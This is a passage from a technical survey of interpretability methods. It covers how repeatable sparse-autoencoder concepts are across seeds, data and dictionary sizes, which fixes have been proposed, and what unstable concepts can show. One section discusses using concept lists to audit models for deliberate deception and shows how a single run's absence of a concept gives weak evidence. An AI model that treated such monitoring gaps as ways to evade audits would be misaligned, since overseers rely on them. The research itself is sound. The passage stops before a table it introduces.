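Peng and colleagues derive three predictions. Many concepts from a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on two different datasets should share the concepts that are common in both datasets. Large SAEs should contain both broad concepts, such as "music", and the narrower ones within them, such as "jazz".

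The tests of the predictions used two models that turn a text into a single vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, and about 90 million texts from 13 data sets. About 70% of the concepts in dictionaries of 4,096 concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 concepts.

For the third prediction, they looked for concepts that detect the first letters of a word. In a dictionary of 512 concepts, one responded to most words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, the closest concept covered only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", which had concepts of their own. The dictionary of 131,072 again had a concept for nearly all words beginning with "a", alongside the narrower ones. But this dip in coverage disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many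 concepts per text as the largest one, so the cause may have been too strict a sparsity limit rather than too small a dictionary.

### Text from different sources

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 concepts on five collections of text. One contained all 13 data sets. Two came from splitting 12 of these by whether they drew on Wikipedia, and the last two came from splitting the same 12 at random. Between 26% and 59% of the concepts had a match in the SAE trained on another collection, and concepts that occurred often in both collections were more likely to match.

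The collections differ less than the description suggests, because some of them overlap. Three data sets appear in both the Wikipedia collection and the first random collection, where they make up 84% of the texts. The highest percentages may come from pairs like this. The random division also doesn't test sampling error, because it assigned whole data sets to one side or the other. For example, one side got a collection of emotional messages, and the other got web pages of instructions.

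It is also unclear how many of the missing matches are due to the data. If the seeds also differed between collections, some concepts would have failed to match even on identical texts. Training a second SAE on each collection with a new seed would give a baseline. For example, if two seeds on the same texts shared only 60% of their concepts, a result of 59% across collections would mean the change of texts had almost no effect.

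PCA did far worse, with at most 15% of its directions matching and a median of 1%. Nearly equal variances probably explain at least part of this, because Peng and colleagues included all 3,072 or 4,096 PCA directions, and most of these are likely to have small variances close to those of their neighbours. Sign flips can't explain it, because they used absolute cosines for PCA.

Peng and colleagues use the PCA result to argue that the SAEs' agreement doesn't come only from similarities between the texts. But PCA is easy to beat, and k-means would be a harder comparison. The SAE results fit the recovery principle, but they also fit the weaker claim that any sparse method finds the most common patterns in English, which most collections of English text share.

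### When the photographs come from another data set

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration on image networks. It explains one scene classifier with two sets of photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had already labelled objects and their parts. The study shows how much an explanation can change when the network and the method stay the same and only the labelled photographs differ. Because the concepts came from these labels and not from factorisation, it doesn't measure whether a method such as ACE or an SAE would find the same concepts again.

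One experiment used the labels in each image to predict the classifier's output. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. A second experiment used NetDissect, which labels individual neurons by the objects that activate them. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two data sets. For example, one neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

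The third test compared concept vectors from linear classifiers, like those of Mikriukov and colleagues. For 32 concepts, the vector learned from ADE20k and the one learned from Pascal had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, although each recognised its concept well on the data set it was learned from.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the data sets' content are responsible. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. An object's surroundings also matter, because a linear classifier learns whatever separates images with the object from images without it. If dogs usually appear on sofas in one data set and on lawns in the other, the concept "sofa" can help to recognise dogs in the first but make recognition less accurate in the second.

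Some of the disagreement could still be sampling error. Because each vector has hundreds of numbers and some concepts have few examples, two classifiers can work equally well even if their vectors point in quite different directions. Training on two separate halves of ADE20k would show how similar the vectors are when the data come from the same source. A cosine of 0.9 between the halves would suggest that the change of data set caused most of the disagreement, while a cosine of 0.1 would suggest that sampling error could account for most of it.

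Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resemble the network's training data. This should reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because ADE20k and Pascal also differ in which objects are common and which occur together. A cleaner test would use the same photographs twice, once as plain crops and once with ACE's grey padding, so that only the preparation differed.

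### One direction with several descriptions

New data can change the meaning an analyst gives to a concept even when its vector stays the same. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, a language model. The sentences for a neuron often had an obvious pattern, but when the researchers searched another data set, they found a different pattern for the same neuron. The same happened with linear combinations of neurons, which, like concept vectors, are directions in activation space. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four data sets.

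The sentences from each data set occupy their own part of BERT's activation space, separate enough that a simple classifier could tell from the activations which data set a sentence came from. A data set's strongest examples of a direction are the sentences in it that lie farthest along that direction. These might be complaints about the plot in a set of film reviews, or lists of dates in a set of encyclopedia articles, but neither describes the direction as a whole.

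Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that have a consistent meaning throughout the space from those whose meaning holds only locally or within one data set. They advise testing any interpretation on several data sets. An analyst can test extracted concepts this way without repeating the extraction, by keeping the dictionary fixed, computing the codes for photographs from another source, and checking whether the concept named "ice rink" is still strongest on ice rinks.

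## Methods that make concepts more repeatable, and what they cost

Two runs with the same seed, data and settings return the same concepts because the second repeats the first's calculations. This happens even if other concepts would fit the activations equally well. Some methods for making concepts repeatable work partly this way, by giving every run the same starting point. Others change the training so that fewer solutions fit.

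Brzozowski and Chung reserve the word "stabilisation" for runs that start with different dictionaries and become more alike during training. If these runs also agree at the end, the activations and the training method must have produced the agreement. Runs that start with the same dictionary may agree only because training changed their dictionaries little.

### Repeated runs that could not differ

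Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*CPG-PAD*, 2026) extracted concepts from CLIP to help face recognition systems detect printed photos and replayed videos. They cut video frames into patches and used semi-NMF to find 15 concepts for real faces and 15 for fake ones. To test stability, they repeated the extraction with one, two or three frames per video, using three seeds for each setting. The average cosine similarity between matched concepts was 0.84 over all 15 concepts, compared with 0.055 for random vectors.

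But their semi-NMF always starts from the same k-means solution, so, as the paper notes, changing the seed added no variation. The nine runs therefore include only three distinct runs. The paper doesn't specify whether the average includes pairs that differ only in their seed. If it does, 9 of the 36 pairs compare identical runs and score 1, and the other 27 average about 0.79. Even those 27 pairs are an easy test, because extra frames from a video usually look much like the first ones. The result shows that the number of frames matters little, but it doesn't show whether a different starting point would lead to other concepts that fit equally well.

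### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE specifically to make dictionaries repeatable. An ordinary SAE can point its concept vectors anywhere, whereas an archetypal SAE builds each one from averages of real activations:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $D$ are the concept vectors. K-means sorts the activations into clusters (32,000 in the main experiments), and the cluster centres become the rows of $C$, which stay fixed during training. Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one concept vector. These are non-negative and add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. $\Lambda$ adds a small correction to each average, no longer than a chosen limit $\delta$, because the centres leave out the most extreme activations.

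For example, if the centres (4, 0) and (0, 4) have weights 0.75 and 0.25, their weighted average is (3, 1). Adding a correction of (0.2, −0.1) gives (3.2, 0.9). Training adjusts the weights, the corrections and the encoder.

This relaxed version had a stability score of 0.927 on DINOv2, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. Their R² was almost the same (89.3 and 89.5), so the higher stability seems to come with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

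The published code, however, starts $W$ as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, so each concept vector starts as the corresponding cluster centre. Runs that share $C$ therefore begin with identical dictionaries, and Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs in the stability test shared it. The TopK SAEs did not start from identical dictionaries.

To separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the starting point, they trained TopK SAEs from the same cluster centres without the constraint. They used rabbit photographs for DINOv2 and Wikipedia text for Pythia 160M. Lower distances mean more similar dictionaries.

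| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the same starting point, the ordinary TopK SAE was more repeatable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. The high agreement therefore didn't depend on the archetypal constraint, which made reconstruction much less accurate on the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

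Brzozowski and Chung then gave two archetypal SAEs different random weights and corrections but the same $C$. The distance between the two dictionaries fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For two TopK SAEs with random starts, it fell to about 0.17. So archetypal SAEs converge, but more slowly than ordinary ones. The random start may have disadvantaged them, though, because a random average of thousands of centred cluster centres can lie close to zero and carry little information about any of them. The experiments also covered only one image class and one layer of one language model, and did not include a search over settings.

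Closely packed concept vectors could also have raised the original score, as with semi-NMF. The archetypal dictionary's stable rank was 5.9, which could give unrelated vectors an average cosine of about 0.17. Rescaling the score so that this baseline counts as 0 lowers it only from 0.927 to 0.91. The true correction is probably larger, because matching favors high cosines and some concepts in the archetypal dictionary are almost duplicates, with cosines of up to 0.97. Close packing may have raised the score, but the shared start is a more serious problem.

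The theoretical argument for stability doesn't settle the matter either. Fel and colleagues prove that if two data matrices $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, two strict archetypal dictionaries of $m$ concepts satisfy

$$\|D-D'\|_F \le \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{m}\,\min(\|A\|_F,\|A'\|_F).$$

With identical data, $\varepsilon$ is 0 but the second term remains. An average of activations can't be longer than the longest activation, so any two dictionaries made of such averages satisfy this bound, even if they share no concepts.

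A test with known objects gives better evidence for archetypal SAEs. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each dictionary as many concepts as there were objects in the set. For each object, they chose the concept and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the image. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time, semi-NMF 83% and TopK 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time for a set of 20 objects and 56% for a set of nine, so the other methods' scores overstate how much they learned.

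A second test measured how closely the concept vectors matched the class directions in a classifier's last layer. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, the average best cosine was 0.56 for a relaxed archetypal SAE with 32,000 concepts and 0.17 for TopK. With 512 concepts, the same archetypal setting scored 0.12, lower than TopK's 0.17. Neither test included a TopK SAE initialized from the cluster centres, so the initialization could also explain part of these gains.

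### Penalties and constraints on the weights

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_F^2+\|W_{\text{dec}}\|_F^2\right)$$

In their language-model SAEs, every concept vector has length 1, so the decoder term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. The penalty keeps shrinking the encoder vectors, while training to reduce the reconstruction error lengthens the useful ones. If a concept reduces the error too little, its encoder vector shrinks to zero and the concept never responds again.

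On Pythia 70M, the share of live concepts that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. The runs had different random starts, so this agreement developed during training. But about 90% of the dictionary died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 concepts when 40 were active per token. The number of shared concepts therefore rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. On handwritten digits the gain was proportionally larger, from about 27 shared concepts to 197 in a dictionary of 1,568.

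Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Training an SAE with about 1,700 concepts and no penalty would test this, but they leave that to future work. If that SAE's concepts agreed equally well across seeds, the penalty would mainly be a convenient way to choose the dictionary size.

Of 300 surviving concepts sampled at random, 115 got no valid description, whereas all 300 sampled without the penalty got one. Among concepts with a description, adding the concept vector to the activations changed the generated text in the expected direction in 13% of trials, compared with 6% without the penalty. Counting the concepts without descriptions as failures lowers the 13% to 8%.

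Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a constraint that keeps the whole dictionary in use. Suppose an input's activations equal one concept vector $v$, and only that concept is active. Its code is $w \cdot v$, where $w$ is the encoder vector (leaving out the bias), so the reconstruction is exact only if $w \cdot v = 1$. Aligned training enforces this for every concept by computing the encoder vector from a free vector $a$:

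$$w = a + \frac{1-a\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

The constraint removes one degree of freedom per concept. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 concepts, aligned TopK SAEs trained from different seeds were more similar to each other than ordinary TopK SAEs were, throughout training. Reconstruction generally improved, and almost no concepts became inactive. Aligned training seems to have the fewest drawbacks of these methods, but the evidence on stability comes from a single layer of one model.

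Another method described in that paper trains two SAEs side by side to find similar concepts, which doubles the compute needed for training. Because the training aims for agreement between the two SAEs, their agreement is not evidence about the activations. A fair test would train two such pairs separately and compare an SAE from one pair with an SAE from the other.

Changing how the loss weighs errors can also help. Gerasimov and colleagues reasoned that unstable concepts might lie in directions where the activations vary little, because ordinary squared error gives these directions little influence. They replaced it with

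$$r^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}r,$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error for one input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary squared error, and with larger $\alpha$ the low-variance directions count for more. Raising $\alpha$ reduced the share of unstable concepts but made reconstruction substantially worse.

### Keeping the concepts that recur

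Gerasimov and colleagues got a better trade-off by combining the results of many runs without changing the training objective. They went through the concepts of several SAEs one at a time and added each to a pool, unless the pool already had a concept with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They then estimated how often each pooled concept reappeared across the source SAEs, and used the 16,384 most frequent as the starting dictionary for a new SAE. They tuned this SAE on about 2 million tokens, compared with the billion used for each source SAE.

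The new SAE explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least frequent concepts did worse than one with random starting weights and the same short training. On four standard tests of SAE quality, the SAE built from frequent concepts did slightly better than an ordinary one on two and slightly worse on the other two. For example, its average score for automatic descriptions was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary SAE, but its score for removing a chosen concept without disturbing others was 0.090, compared with 0.107.

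The main drawback is having to train the source SAEs, although a modest number was enough to make most of the selected concepts stable. With only a few sources, however, the estimated frequencies are rough.

Pooling can't fill a dictionary with stable concepts if there aren't enough of them. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about 52% of a dictionary was stable, or roughly 8,500 concepts, so a dictionary of 16,384 has to include less reliable ones. In the example Gerasimov and colleagues show, every selected concept had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before tuning, but tuning pushed some below that. The ordinary training objective can therefore undo part of the selection, so an analyst who tunes longer to improve reconstruction should measure stability again afterwards.

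Unlike a shared start, pooling relies on agreement between SAEs that began with different weights. But it selects concepts that recur within one group of SAEs, so it favours those that happened to recur in that group. Repeating the whole procedure with a second group would measure repeatability more fairly. For example, one could split the 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained into two halves, build a dictionary from each, and compare the dictionaries.

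### Ordering, averaging and consensus

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs whose concepts come in a fixed order. During training, the SAE has to rebuild activations from only its first concept, its first two, its first three and so on, which pushes the most useful concepts to the front. In a linear autoencoder whose concept vectors are at right angles, this training recovers the individual PCA directions instead of only the subspace they span.

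For SAEs, the guarantee is much weaker. The theorem assumes the dictionary is already unique up to order and scale, and shows that the ordered loss also fixes the order. One-to-one matching already ignores order, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a higher stability score.

Ordering might still help training find a good solution. In a test with 100 known vectors, the average matched cosine between seeds was 0.66 for ordered SAEs and 0.57 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The ordered SAEs also recovered the known vectors better (0.81 against 0.48). But this test froze the concepts one by one during training, unlike the experiments on real language models.

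On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which order groups of concepts but not the concepts within a group. The first thousand or so concepts were more stable in the ordered SAEs, but average stability over all 4,096 was lower and reconstruction was slightly worse. Ordered SAEs are therefore better suited to listing the main concepts than to finding rare ones.

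In the same study, Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different collections of text but with the same seed, so the SAEs had the same starting values. The average matched cosine was about 0.8, and the order of the concepts was almost identical. They suspect the SAEs agreed because the later concepts hardly moved from those starting values.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) averages the reconstructions of several SAEs trained from different starting weights. This is equivalent to one large SAE containing every concept from all of them. If each run independently has a 30% chance of finding a concept, an ensemble of eight has a 94% chance of containing it (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94). Ensembles should help with concepts that single runs miss. But when runs divide the same subspace along different axes, an ensemble keeps all the versions. An ensemble of eight also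 has a dictionary eight times as large as a single SAE's, with up to eight near-copies of each stable concept.

Researchers who apply NMF to gene activity or ICA to brain scans often use consensus methods. They repeat the factorisation many times, cluster the components from all the runs and keep the centres of the tight clusters. This works well when most runs find nearly the same components and a few stop at worse solutions.

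Averaging can also hide an ambiguity. In the earlier three-image example, the first concept can point anywhere from (1, 0) to (2, 1), a range of about 27 degrees, without any loss of accuracy. If repeated runs end evenly across that range, two analysts who each average a hundred runs will both get a direction about 13 degrees from (1, 0), although nothing in the activations favours it. A consensus result should therefore include the spread within each cluster, which would reveal the problem.

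### What a study should report

A study should report what differed between its runs, since "different seeds" can mean several things. Brzozowski and Chung confirmed from the code that Song and colleagues changed the starting weights but kept the order of the data. The archetypal runs changed the order of the data but kept the same starting dictionary, which is the part that matters most. Measuring the distance between the runs' dictionaries before training, and again at intervals, takes little extra work and makes a shared start obvious.

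The number of runs limits what a study can claim about any one concept. If a concept reappears in all of three further runs, its true reappearance probability could still be as low as 0.37, at the 95% confidence level. This lower bound rises to 0.74 if the concept reappears in all of ten further runs, and to 0.95 if it reappears in all of 59. Counting pairs instead of runs overstates the evidence, because ten runs give 45 pairs but only ten independent dictionaries.

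Papers also need to state their matching rule and how they treat dead concepts. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the weight penalty raised the strict count from 1.7% to 12.5% of all concepts but lowered the lenient count from 48% to 43%, so whether the penalty appears to help depends on which count is reported. *PhysSAE* sets a useful example by giving the mean and median cosine over all pairs of runs, and the shares of matches above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A chance level from shuffled or unrelated dictionaries of the same size would make such figures easier to compare across layers and methods.

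Finally, the published dictionary should list how often each concept reappeared, along with its vector and description. An analyst who wants to use "rabbit ears" can then check that concept directly, since it may not recur even in a dictionary where 90% of the concepts do.

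## What unstable concepts can and cannot show about a model

Whether repeated runs agree or disagree is not enough evidence to conclude whether the extraction found the concepts that the model really uses.

### When the runs disagree

Written out in steps, the argument from disagreement is:

1. If extraction revealed the concepts a model uses, separate runs would return the same concepts.
2. Separate runs return different concepts.
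3. Therefore extraction does not reveal the concepts a model uses.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

Premise 1 assumes that a model uses one definite set of concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue for something close to this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they claim that a network's intermediate computations amount to a unique internal explanation of its outputs. An account of the network has "explanatory faithfulness" if its steps match those computations, and only "behavioural faithfulness" if it gives the same outputs through different steps. But they leave open how a network stores the variables it computes with. For example, the days of the week form a circle in Llama's activations, so there is no single concept vector for every run to find. Gerasimov and colleagues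 think that many unstable concepts in GPT-2 are likewise different axes for the same subspace.

Premise 1 can fail even when every concept has its own direction. Suppose a model uses 20,000 equally common concepts and a dictionary has room for 10,000. If each run fills its dictionary with a random selection of the model's concepts, two runs will share only about half their entries. This difference shows that both dictionaries are incomplete, but not that any entry is wrong.

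Premise 2 is true of only part of a dictionary. About half the concepts in GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run, and the argument gives no reason to doubt those. A narrower conclusion does follow from the seed experiments. If two runs return different lists, at most one can be the complete list of the model's concepts.

Tests on synthetic data, where the correct concepts are known, give better evidence that extraction can miss a model's concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made synthetic activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known concept vectors, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the vectors, and TopK SAEs recovered 43%. All four types explained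 about 71% of the variation, so an analyst could not have told from the reconstruction that concepts were missing. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most common.

### When the runs agree

The argument from recurrence runs the other way:

1. These concepts recur in every run.
2. If a concept recurs in every run, the model uses it.
3. Therefore the model uses these concepts.

"Every run" means only the runs that someone has carried out, usually with one method, dictionary size and data set. Changing any of these can remove a concept. For example, some concepts in the small dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained had no match in a larger one.

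Premise 2 is the weaker one, because runs can agree for reasons unrelated to what the model uses. The method may make the same mistake each time, as PCA does when it blends correlated concepts. The pattern may also come from the data rather than from anything the network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of this last kind by extracting concepts from networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained TopK SAEs on the activations and had another language model describe 100 randomly chosen concepts from each SAE. To score a description, they marked words in a text and asked the language model whether the marks matched the places where the concept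 was active.

For the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The scores dropped to near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, so that the network could not recognise repeated words. In the smallest model, random weights did lower the scores.

One possible cause is that random layers preserve patterns already present in text. Suppose a layer's input is $x = Dz$, where the codes $z$ are sparse. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

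$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same codes and new concept vectors. A concept for a particular word could therefore be active on the same inputs after the random layer as before it. Real layers are not linear, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results.

The concepts did differ between the random and trained models. With random weights, concepts in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few words. In the trained models, concepts in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if those layers compute something more abstract. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average description score cannot show that SAEs find more in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

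Their experiment scored descriptions and did not test whether the concepts recurred. It is therefore a stronger objection to inferring that a model learned a concept because the concept has a clear meaning than to inferring it because the concept recurs. When Gerasimov and colleagues tested recurrence on a model with random weights, they found far fewer stable concepts than in a trained model. Agreement between runs thus seems to distinguish learned from unlearned structure better than description scores do.

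An analyst can apply the same control to a single concept by training SAEs on a copy of the network with random weights and looking for a concept that is active on the same inputs. The concepts' vectors can't be meaningfully compared because the two networks' activation spaces are unrelated. If the concept also appears in the random copy, its recurrence is no longer evidence that the trained model learned it. The trained model may still use the concept, since any language model has to represent the current word.

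A model can also learn something that it doesn't use for a given output. Removing stable concepts harmed GPT-2's predictions, but the tests removed them in groups, so any one of them could still have no effect. Testing a single concept requires changing it and checking whether the output changes.

### Which claims need stable concepts

Some statements about a model still hold if the next run returns an entirely different dictionary, while others no longer hold if a few concepts change. The examples below are about an image classifier that recognises hockey arenas.

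| Claim | Example | What has to repeat between runs | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| This direction affects the output | Removing this vector lowers the "hockey arena" score | nothing | Remove it, and compare the effect with that of random directions |
| The model represents X | This layer's activations show whether a photograph contains an ice rink | the ability to detect X, though not the vector | Predict X on new labelled photographs, with a random-weight network for comparison |
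| X matters more than Y | "Ice rink" counts for more than "scoreboard" | both concepts and their ranking | Recalculate the ranking in every run |
| The model does not represent X | Nothing in this layer distinguishes ice from a polished floor | the absence, across seeds, dictionary sizes and data | Train a classifier to detect X from the activations |
| This is the full list of its concepts | These 3,840 concepts are all that the layer contains | the whole dictionary, across seeds, sizes and data | Add concepts from other runs and see whether the error falls |

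A claim about a direction's effect on the network can be tested even if other runs don't find the same direction. A direction is a list of numbers, and anyone can test it on the network, however it was found. The result depends on how the analyst removes the direction. Kumar and Ahuja point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. It can also produce activations unlike any the network computes from real images, which makes the network's behavior unpredictable. Comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same size helps show whether it is specific to the concept.

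"The model represents X" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, the activations contain information about X, and a concept from a single run can establish this if it detects X reliably on new inputs. For example, protein databases confirmed zinc-binding concepts in Boltz-1 even though other runs lacked them. In the stronger sense, X is a separate unit in the model's computation. Reliable detection does not establish this, because a classifier could detect "ice rink" by combining directions for white surfaces, barriers and crowds. Finding the same direction in many runs supports the stronger claim, unless the method itself favors that direction.

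Importance rankings are fragile because the scores change with the factorisation. Suppose one run gives "dog's face" a score of 0.4 and "fur" 0.3. If another run splits the face into "eyes" and "muzzle" with 0.2 each, "fur" moves to the top although the network has not changed. "Fur" can change rank even if both runs give it the same vector and score, so an analyst also has to check that the runs divided the other concepts in the same way.

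### Absence from one run

Claims that a model lacks a concept matter most when someone wants to rule out a behavior. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list every feature of a model and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. A concept's absence from the list would then count as evidence of safety.

How much evidence it gives depends on how often a run would find the concept if the model had it. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't represent deliberate deception, and that a run would find the concept 30% of the time if it were there. When one run fails to find it, the probability that the model represents deception falls only from 50% to

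$$\frac{0.5\cdot0.7}{0.5\cdot0.7+0.5}\approx 41\%.$$

After ten independent failures to find a concept, the probability would be 3%. But runs with the same settings tend to miss the same concepts. If a concept is too rare for a dictionary of that size, the chance of finding it is close to zero in every run, and the analyst would learn almost nothing from a hundred failures.

Paulo and Belrose give examples of concepts that a single run can miss. One of their SAEs had a concept for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Its best available match in an SAE trained with another seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model did not distinguish such citations.

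When an SAE lacks a concept, its reconstruction error can be higher on inputs where that concept is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2. The SAE with 1,536 concepts had one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest vectors in the SAE with 768 concepts had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's average squared error rose from 2.70 on inputs where the "make sure" concept was inactive to 3.29 where it was active, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The pattern was similar on average for all 657 concepts that the smaller SAE lacked.

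An analyst with labelled examples of X can make the same comparison, but a higher error on those examples proves little by itself, because even the SAE that had the "make sure" concept did worse on inputs that contained it. Training a classifier on the labelled activations is a more direct test. If the classifier fails despite plentiful examples, that is better evidence that X is absent than any number of runs that didn't find it, although the result applies only to one layer and one kind of classifier.

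To claim that a list is complete, one would have to show that no other run has anything to add. Leask and colleagues developed a test for this called stitching, which inserts concepts from one SAE into another. Suppose the second SAE leaves an error $r$ on some input, and the inserted concept has a vector $v$ of length 1 and a code $c$. The squared error then changes by

$$\|r-cv\|^2-\|r\|^2 = c^2-2c\,(r\cdot v).$$

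Adding a concept to a smaller SAE reduces the reconstruction error only if $r\cdot v > c/2$, where $r$ is the error vector before the addition, $v$ is the concept's unit direction and $c$ is its activation. This means more than half of the concept's contribution must have been missing. If the SAE already represents the concept, adding it again counts it twice and the error rises. In GPT-2, concepts with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, while those with a similarity above 0.7 to at least one entry tended to increase it.

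Leask and colleagues stitched dictionaries of different sizes by inserting concepts from one into the other. Doing the same with dictionaries from two seeds would help to explain why a concept from the first run has no match in the second. Inserting the concept should reduce the second dictionary's reconstruction error if the second run missed it, but increase the error if that run already covers the same subspace with other axes.

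### Whether other tests can choose between runs

If two runs disagree, an analyst might try to pick the better one by comparing how readable their concepts are, how well they detect known properties, or how precisely they edit the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much these scores depend on what an SAE has learned. They trained some SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in the ordinary way. In others, they fixed the concept vectors at random directions ("frozen decoder"), fixed the encoder vectors instead ("frozen encoder"), or kept each concept vector's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above ("soft-frozen").

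These restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting properties such as sentiment with a single concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. An edit might change the country a model assigns to Paris, and the editing score is high if the model still gives the right language for the city.

In one setting, the SAE with a frozen decoder detected properties as well as the trained SAE, with both scoring 0.70. Yet two frozen dictionaries with different seeds would have no concepts in common, because among 73,728 uniformly random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest match to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's size explains the good scores, since some of its many concepts will fit almost any property by chance.

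In the same experiments, however, frozen decoders scored only 0.57–0.62 for editing, against 0.72–0.74 for trained SAEs. For one type of SAE, they explained 58% of the variation, against 85% for the trained ones. So these tests can distinguish a random dictionary from a trained one. The soft-frozen SAEs did much better, but their vectors were less random than the name suggests, since a cosine of 0.8 lets training determine 36% of a vector's squared length.

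Soft-frozen vectors still can't move far enough to make two runs agree. Starting from a cosine of 0.1 with a given target, a soft-frozen vector can reach a cosine of about 0.68. If two runs with different random starts both moved towards the same target, their vectors would have a cosine of about 0.68², or 0.46, with each other, which is too low to count as a match. The runs could both get good scores and still fail the usual stability test.

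Tests that intervene on the network are stricter, but they can also leave many candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check a very large number of explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each explanation had to specify the steps the network carries out, as a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, and where in the network each step takes place.

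The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could still compute XOR with everything else removed. They found 85 and could interpret each as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out the steps. An assignment of steps to neurons passed if replacing a step's value in the network changed the output exactly as replacing it in the algorithm would. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different assignments in total.

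The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but not to one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do the work of those layers.

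The totals are large partly because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if both name the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it. They also studied circuits in tiny networks, not dictionaries of concepts. But their result does limit what an analyst can infer from a successful intervention. If editing run 1's "ice rink" concept changes the output as predicted, that does not rule out run 2's different concept, which may pass the same test. A failed prediction would still count against the concept being tested.

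Kumar and Ahuja exposed a more basic problem with measures of faithfulness. They used the weights of an image classifier's final layer as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced the concept vectors too. Under a sound measure, the score should get worse at each step. The table shows, for three measures, how often the class predicted from the explanation matched the network's prediction.

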